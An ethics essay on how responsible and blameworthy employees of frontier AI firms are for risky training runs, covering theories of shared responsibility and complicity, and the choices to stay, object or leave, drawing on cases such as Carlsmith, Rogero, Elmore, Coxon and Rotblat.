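Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, although people tend to picture shared responsibility as a pie, with smaller slices when more people are involved. Suppose a gunman shoots an unusually hardy victim, who dies only because a second gunman shoots him at the same moment. The first gunman needed the second one's help, but whenever he shoots anyone he needs other conditions to hold too, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest and nothing standing in the way. Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that one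 of these conditions is another person's act. On his view, each gunman is as responsible for the death as if he had killed the victim alone.

In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that people should have to pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. Tort law usually holds a defendant liable for the whole loss or for none of it. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, and the chance of a crash was 90% given the drunkenness and 20% given the storm. By the method in *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, and the storm about 18%. The driver would owe 82% of the loss, and nobody would owe the rest.

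Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman that there is no pie, but disagrees about the hardy victim. If either bullet would have killed the victim, each gunman is fully responsible, because each fired a shot that was enough. If it took both bullets, each is only partly responsible, because his shot did only part of the work. His responsibility would be just as partial if the second gun had gone off by itself on a shelf, with no second gunman to take a slice. (Chockler and Halpern's measure ranks the two cases the other way round, because a gunman whose bullet was necessary could have prevented the death alone.)

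The disagreement depends partly on whether one cause can contribute more than another, which Zimmerman denies. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that most current accounts are wrong to treat causation as all-or-nothing. People ask which of two factories did more to pollute a river, and the question seems to make sense.

Suppose the firm divides the work of 60 engineers among 6,000 people, and needs all of them. On Zimmerman's view, all 6,000 are fully responsible for the run, provided they take part freely and knowingly. On Kaiserman's view, each does about a hundredth of what an engineer did before, so each is less responsible. On either view, hiring 6,000 people to work on something unrelated wouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility for the run, including the chief executive's.

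Kaiserman's view seems more accurate, because someone who works on the training run for an afternoon is not as responsible for it as someone who works on it for a year. But a small share of an enormous wrong can still be large. One six-thousandth of the run's 160 million expected deaths is about 27,000. A person can also be less responsible for an outcome without being less to blame. The gunman who didn't know his victim was hardy thought his own bullet would be enough to kill him, and he may deserve as much blame as if it had been.

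If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, partial liability would still leave someone who contributed one six-thousandth of it owing about $1.7 billion. That is a good reason to keep the rule that employers pay for their employees' wrongs, whatever the right theory of blame is.

The chief executive is no less to blame because other people do the technical work. Blomberg argues that whether a man shoots his victim or brings about the same death through another free agent does not in itself affect how much he is to blame. The man who acts through someone else and the person who fires the shot can both be fully to blame for the one death, since by "fully" Blomberg means without excuse and in proportion to the badness that each person intended and foresaw.

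Working in a group can even increase the number of things a person is to blame for. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish this from how much the person is to blame. They argue that members of a group that does harm can be to blame for one another's contributions, and that this blame extends further the more the members share intentions, influence each other and have common knowledge. An engineer in a close-knit team might therefore be partly to blame for a colleague's decision to skip a test, while an engineer on another floor who had never heard of the test probably would not be. The scores in the table measure only how much each person is to blame, not how many things they are to blame for.

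### Whether the factors multiply

Multiplying has the advantage that a person with no responsibility gets no blame, but many other rules share it. One could, for example, take the lower of responsibility and contribution. The table compares three rules, using the original values.

| Person | Multiply | Take the lower | Take the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Investor with a board seat | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
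| Investor without one | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Engineer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Averaging is a poor rule, because it would blame the bank teller at gunpoint for making a large contribution. Taking the lower value is harder to dismiss. The chief executive ranks first and the investor with a board seat second under all three rules, but the gaps between scores vary widely. The chief executive scores about eleven times as much as the engineer if the factors are multiplied, nine times as much if the lower value is taken, and only about twice as much if they are averaged. The formula therefore doesn't show that a chief executive is eleven times as blameworthy as an engineer.

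Lawson (2013) would reject both multiplying and taking the lower value, because he thinks blame doesn't require a causal contribution. Under the formula, someone who contributes nothing and doesn't share the wrongful purpose gets zero. Lepora and Goodin can partly answer this objection because they judge contributions in advance, so code that the firm later discards still counts.

Lepora and Goodin's answer is weaker when there are more contributors than the work requires. If all 100 engineers are almost certain to take part, each one's centrality is close to zero, and a firm could lower every engineer's score by recruiting more people than it needs. In reply, Lepora and Goodin suggest in *On complicity and compromise* that the pilots' acts at Dresden together made up the firebombing, which would make the pilots co-principals and not merely contributors. The same could be true of engineers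 who carry out the training run. This avoids the wrong verdict, but only because the formula would no longer apply to those engineers.

The numbers also look more exact than they are. Nobody can tell whether an investor's responsibility is 0.6 or 0.7, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.12 means nothing. A review of *On complicity and compromise* described the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to help people think through their own situations. It can do that without numerical scores. An engineer could ask which factor is highest in their own case and whether they could lower it.

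Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the need to compare contributions. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman criticise writers who hold that voters and munitions workers usually contribute too little, or too remotely, to an unjust war to be legitimate targets. These writers, they argue, have no theory of what makes one contribution larger than another. Anyone who says that the payroll clerk contributes too little to deserve blame needs such a theory too.

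### Pressure to keep a job

An engineer who would lose her job by refusing seems less free than one who could refuse without penalty. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* discusses the bank teller at gunpoint and then an engineer whose employer threatens to fire her unless she helps build an oppressive system. It classes both as complicit collaborators, people who go along with somebody else's wrongful plan. It would be natural to treat the engineer's case as a milder version of the teller's and score her voluntariness at perhaps 0.5.

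An engineer threatened with dismissal can still think clearly and control what she does. The threat gives her a reason to comply, which she can weigh against her reasons to refuse. A large bonus might influence her just as strongly, and few people would say she took it involuntarily.

Pressure can still count in her favour. Someone whose family would have to leave the country if she lost her job gives up far more by refusing than someone with three other offers, so it is reasonable to demand less of her. Lowering her voluntariness score is the wrong way to account for this, because a score of 0.5 would halve her blame whether the wrong was trivial or enormous. Fear of losing a job might be a good excuse for helping with a slightly misleading advertisement, but it is a much weaker excuse for helping to impose a 2% chance of catastrophe.

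## Staying to reduce the risk, objecting, and leaving

Fear of losing a job is one reason to stay at a frontier AI firm. Some people who work there think the industry is reckless, but say they stay because they expect to make the result less dangerous. If they are right, they are helping with a wrong and also doing the best thing they can.

### Doing the right thing and still being complicit

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrong remains wrong in itself, but can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. One of their main cases comes from humanitarian work, which Lepora knows as a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled abroad among the refugees, took control of camps and diverted some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières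 pulled out. Other agencies stayed and kept refugees alive, but they also supplied the killers. In Lepora and Goodin's view, an agency that stayed may have chosen correctly, but it still had a part in what the killers did with the supplies.

On the opposing view, someone whose act was justified has nothing to answer for. Suppose the safety researcher in the standing case made the run much less dangerous, and could have done so only from inside the firm. A critic who blames her for joining implies that she should have left everyone in more danger. Gardner partly agrees with this view, since he thinks a good enough justification may mean that she is not an accomplice at all.

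The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a person can owe something to others without being to blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Nobody would blame the hiker, but the hiker still owes the owner compensation. Likewise, the safety researcher may deserve no criticism for her decision and still owe an explanation to the people the run endangers, since they never agreed to the trade-off she made. She also has a reason to keep looking for a way to do the same good without helping the firm.

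This justification requires that working at the firm be the only way to reduce the risk, so a researcher who could do equally useful work at a university or a government institute can't use it, however much good she does at the firm.

### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, accepts most of what the firms' critics say. When he explained the move in November 2025, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and said that Anthropic itself might cause this or help cause it. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify it. In his view, the only serious argument for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is that somebody else might build it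 anyway.

He joined partly because he thought the good Anthropic could do as a leading firm probably outweighed the harm of its contribution to the race. A leading firm can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for rivals and support regulation. The AI industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison can mislead, because without the company its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better.

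He also did not think the answer settled whether he should work there. Someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm, as George in Williams's example might have done by slowing the weapons research.

In a footnote, Carlsmith asks whether good effects are enough to justify joining a harmful organisation. As a first approximation, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining does harm unless the good done by the person's own work outweighs it. Even if it does, a moral rule may still forbid joining. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, adds another difficulty, because people who reason alike tend to choose alike. Someone deciding whether to join may therefore need to consider what would happen if all of them made the same choice.

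Suppose 40 researchers each correctly calculate that joining a frontier AI firm would slightly lower the risk from its training run if the other 39 stayed where they were. If all 40 join, the government institutes and outside groups that might have checked the firm lose the people they needed, and the total risk could rise.

Carlsmith leaves the question open, but reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right, by all of these tests, to work on safety at AI firms. An intuition about people one knows and respects is weak evidence. He also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people working on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

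He uses similar reasoning to explain why Anthropic need not shut down alone. Some rivals say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice doesn't affect theirs. This is a good answer for those rivals, but it doesn't cover a firm that would slow down if others did. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators suggests that at least one rival responds to what Anthropic does.

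80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) favours safety research, information security and work on policies for releasing models carefully. It argues that these jobs can reduce risk even at a firm that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, from research on larger models to marketing, sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the firm's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. 80,000 Hours expects building bigger models to speed up dangerous progress more than adapting finished ones for customers does.

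This puts the payroll clerk in the same category as the capabilities engineer, which would be odd as a judgment of blame. But 80,000 Hours is advising people who want to do as much good as possible and could often work elsewhere. Such people can have reason to turn down the clerk's job even if a clerk who takes it deserves little blame.

### The case against

Several promising software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI firm, and he always says no. He thinks the firms' main product is research that makes AI more capable, and that their safety work contributes to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It helps make models do what people want, but it also helped turn them into chatbots that firms could sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that this technique arguably sped up the field, but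 guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance.

Rogero also thinks that most safety work at the firms "enables or excuses" building larger models. Such work can make a training run more likely to go ahead, an effect that is easy to overlook when measuring how much safer the work made the run. The figures below are invented and leave out the possibility that a rival replaces the run if the firm cancels it.

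| What the safety researcher does | Chance that the run goes ahead | Risk if it does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the firm | 80% | 2% | 1.60% |
| Joins, and her results reassure the board | 90% | 1.8% | 1.62% |
| Joins, and a bad result can stop the run | 70% | 1.8% | 1.26% |

In the second row, her work makes the run safer but slightly increases the overall risk to the world. If the catastrophe is extinction, that means 1.6 million more expected deaths than if she had stayed out. To break even, she would have to cut the run's own risk by a ninth. In the third row, she does the same technical work but prevents about 27 million expected deaths, because the firm is prepared to act on what she finds.

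Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, worries more about what the job does to the person. Elmore (2025) argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* that one new employee can't influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". In 2016 she thought safety-minded people should join OpenAI, but she believes ChatGPT's success ended whatever influence they had. She thinks the greatest harm is that people stop speaking about the danger because they have signed agreements, want to remain employable or defer to friends at the firms.

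Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that he had not seen people inevitably become corrupted, and that insiders can be better informed and may be taken more seriously by the public. He also thought her argument showed at most that some people, not everyone, should keep their distance from the firms. Elmore's word "will" is too strong. But people who have changed their minds under social pressure usually think they were persuaded, so neither their own reports nor a friend's impression can show that such corruption is rare.

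Elmore's argument is also in tension with Rogero's. Asked what would happen if all safety-minded staff left, Elmore said almost nothing would change at the firms. If that is true, these employees can't be doing much to speed the firms up or to make their runs more likely. Her case then depends on what people could achieve outside, which is a stronger reason to leave than to call those who stay complicit in a catastrophe.

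Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a stranger conclusion, that making AI safer can itself be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. If she gets it, she will fall from a height that could kill her, when she would otherwise have broken a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

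1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They mean one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. If you expect an act to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that destruction doesn't take the precision that safety does. Someone else might reject the second premise by arguing that we can prepare to limit the damage, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can undo a death.

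Another possible reply is that we shouldn't focus on the first failure. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but of course you should save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is like this, because the later disasters may not be inevitable. A small disaster might frighten people into preventing a big one.

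The first premise needs the most support. A 2% risk is far from certain failure, though failure would become almost certain over enough runs if nobody stopped. But the climbing example leaves out the most useful thing a bystander could do, which is to persuade the climber to come down. A safety researcher whose results can stop a run is doing something like that. If her results only ever help the firm launch the next, more powerful model, she is more like a bystander who gives the climber chalk.

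### Where the two sides part

Carlsmith and Rogero agree that the danger is enormous and that no firm has an adequate plan for superintelligence. They disagree about whether a firm would act on bad news. Rogero thinks the best test of a developer is whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop, and that every major firm fails this test. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

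The events of 2026 do not fully support either view. OpenAI reportedly shelved a model after a bad test result, which is more than one would expect if Rogero were right, but no leading firm has quit the race to develop frontier AI.

Rogero and Carlsmith also disagree about what people can achieve outside the firms. Rogero thinks that governments could bring about a global halt, and that dismissing the idea is self-defeating. Carlsmith wants international restraint too, but he thinks somebody has to use the extra time to learn how to build these systems safely, and that researchers shouldn't rely on very long pauses. 80,000 Hours adds that insiders often have better models, more computing power and more information. If Rogero is right about what outsiders can do, few people could claim that joining a firm was the only way to achieve the greater good.

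An employee who decides carefully whether to stay, object or leave can be wrong without being much to blame. Someone replying to Elmore suggested precautions for people who join anyway, including living on much less than the salary, keeping friends outside the firm and announcing in advance what would make them leave. The last is the most informative, because an employee who can't name anything the firm might do that would make them leave is probably not staying to reduce the risk, even if they gave that as their reason for joining.

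### Objecting and carrying on

Suppose an engineer tells the chief executive that a training run is reckless, the chief executive approves it anyway, and the engineer goes back to work. Her code contributes as much as it did before, but her objection shows that she doesn't share the aim of going ahead despite the risk, so she is less to blame than a colleague who wanted to hurry. Her objection also proves that she knew about the danger. That doesn't make her more to blame than a colleague who knew as much and kept quiet, although the colleague will find it easier to plead ignorance later.

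An objection counts for more if it could have worked. A reasoned memo that reaches the chief executive in time is an attempt to prevent the wrong, unlike complaining over lunch. If the chief executive says no, the engineer still has to decide whether to help, and having objected is a poor excuse for helping.

Employees who want their objections to succeed have to choose when to raise them. 80,000 Hours advises them to be selective about what they contest and points out that criticism is more persuasive from someone who is very good at the job. At a frontier firm, this can mean gaining influence over a dangerous project by helping it advance. Rogero adds that whistleblowers usually get only one chance, because the firm can move them away from sensitive work afterwards. This gives them a reason to wait for clearer evidence, and they may wait until it is too late. Until an employee objects,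 outsiders can't tell whether they ever intend to use their influence.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta objected together by signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 names, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

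The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they said the world currently lacks such tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they were asking for preparations and not for anyone to slow down yet. The heads of both leading firms supported the idea. Amodei had signed, and Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed a "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

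It is consistent to sign such a letter and keep training models, though critics may find it absurd. Axios describes a belief that the industry may soon have to slow down but that any firm doing so alone would lose too much. Someone who holds that belief can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop first, just as people who vote for higher taxes rarely pay the government extra in the meantime.

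A signatory's position can be consistent without being justified. A fisherman who campaigns for quotas but overfishes until they arrive does the same damage to the lake as one who doesn't campaign. The comparison with taxes is also too favourable to the signatories, because declining to pay extra tax doesn't put strangers in danger. Signatories who think their own firm's next training run is reckless need some other defence for working on it, such as the belief that their work makes it safer.

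A junior engineer who signs the letter may use up most of their influence. Amodei, who also signed, can approve or cancel training runs and can offer to stop if named rivals do. Asking the government to develop tools used very little of his influence, and less than his commitment in September to admit outside evaluators.

The signatories also showed that employees of rival firms can organise, at least when it involves little sacrifice. They could use the same method for harder commitments. In the standing case, the engineers could pledge to refuse to work on the run once 41 of the 100 had signed. Nobody would have to refuse alone, and the run would stop the day the pledge took effect. An engineer who wouldn't sign could not use the lack of coordination as an excuse.

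### Two people who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. When he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. The project carried on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

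Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. He wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the firms' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers could see the dangers but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

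The next day he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected the race to make firms cut corners (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). This is compatible with his original charge, because a firm can follow all its safety procedures and still be reckless if they are not good enough for what it is building. But it does make his testimony poor evidence for any claim that Anthropic was breaking its own rules.

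Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused, so he stands to profit if it does well. But his warnings are not good for OpenAI's business, so owning the shares gives no reason to doubt his sincerity.

Rotblat had a specific reason for taking part and left when it no longer applied. An employee who stays to reduce the risk ought to be able to do the same. Coxon's decision was less clear-cut. He had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety and moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, but the change didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom". A week is too short to find out whether staying would have done any good. Unlike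 Rotblat, he could say publicly why he was leaving, and his post had more than 115 million views within two days.

In that post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he urged researchers who stayed to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would all happen anyway. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American firms more feasible. If so, people learned some of the lesson that Cappelen and colleagues expect from a small disaster, but from a failure that killed nobody.

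Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Hubinger and Coxon seem to know and believe much the same things, so any difference in blame between them must come from what they do. Hubinger's defence is that his work makes disaster less likely. His own account of the firm's progress makes success look doubtful, but research with a small chance of preventing extinction can still be well worth doing. The harder question for him, included in the table, is whether his presence also makes it easier for Anthropic to go ahead. Saying publicly that there is no plan probably makes going ahead harder.

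His reply is also a counterexample to the claim that employees can't speak about the danger, but it is only one case, from a senior researcher at a firm that warns its own investors of extinction. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press and are much more frightened in private. If that is true, Elmore is right about many people, though not everyone.

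### What people owe after they leave

Leaving stops a person from contributing anything new, but the firm keeps what they have already built. Coxon was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and his work remained in it after he resigned. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* discusses someone who helps to plan a heist and then backs out. That person is a co-principal in the conspiracy and, though not a co-principal in the robbery, is still complicit in it. Similarly, an engineer who designs the training method and resigns a week before the run has still helped with it, even though they did not carry it out.

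Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, an accomplice who withdraws before the crime remains liable unless they make their earlier help wholly ineffective, warn the police in time or otherwise make a proper effort to prevent the crime. The engineer can't make colleagues forget the training method, so the remaining option is to try to prevent the run. By this standard, resigning publicly and giving reasons does more than quietly moving to another job. Rotblat could do very little at the time because he had promised to stay silent.

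Blame for past work depends on what the person knew when they did it. An engineer who had good reason to think a project was safe does not become blameworthy by learning later that it was not, but they may still owe something. The philosopher Erin Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, argues that people who take part in a collective wrong can have duties to repair it even if their contribution was marginal and they are not individually to blame. Someone has to bear the burden of the damage, and she thinks it is often fairer for the participants to bear it than to leave it with the victims or pass it to people who had no part in the wrong.

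Kelly thinks complicity depends on people acting together. On her view, the last driver to cross a bridge in Minneapolis before it collapsed in 2007 may have weakened it to breaking point, but owes nothing because the drivers were not acting together. An engineer at a frontier AI firm, by contrast, coordinates with colleagues every day. Kelly also thinks that accepting benefits from a group's wrong, even indirectly, can be enough to make a member complicit. A former employee who keeps shares in a firm they consider reckless therefore remains connected to it. One way to make amends would be to use the proceeds to reduce the danger.

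Her other forms of repair include telling the truth, repudiating the wrong, helping victims and reforming institutions. Before a catastrophe there is nobody to compensate, so a former employee's repair must mostly be prevention. They could explain to regulators how firms decide that a model is safe, or help outside researchers know where to look for problems. Rotblat spent much of the next half-century on work of this kind. He turned to medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Few people could do as much, and it would be unreasonable to demand it of someone who spent a year fixing bugs.

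The duty to repair can also be a reason not to leave yet. Suppose the engineer who built the containment for the run discovers that it is weak, and nobody else understands it well enough to fix it. Resigning immediately would end her part in the project but leave everyone else exposed to the weakness. She should probably stay until she has fixed it or persuaded the chief executive to stop the run. If the firm won't let her do either, she should resign and tell people why.
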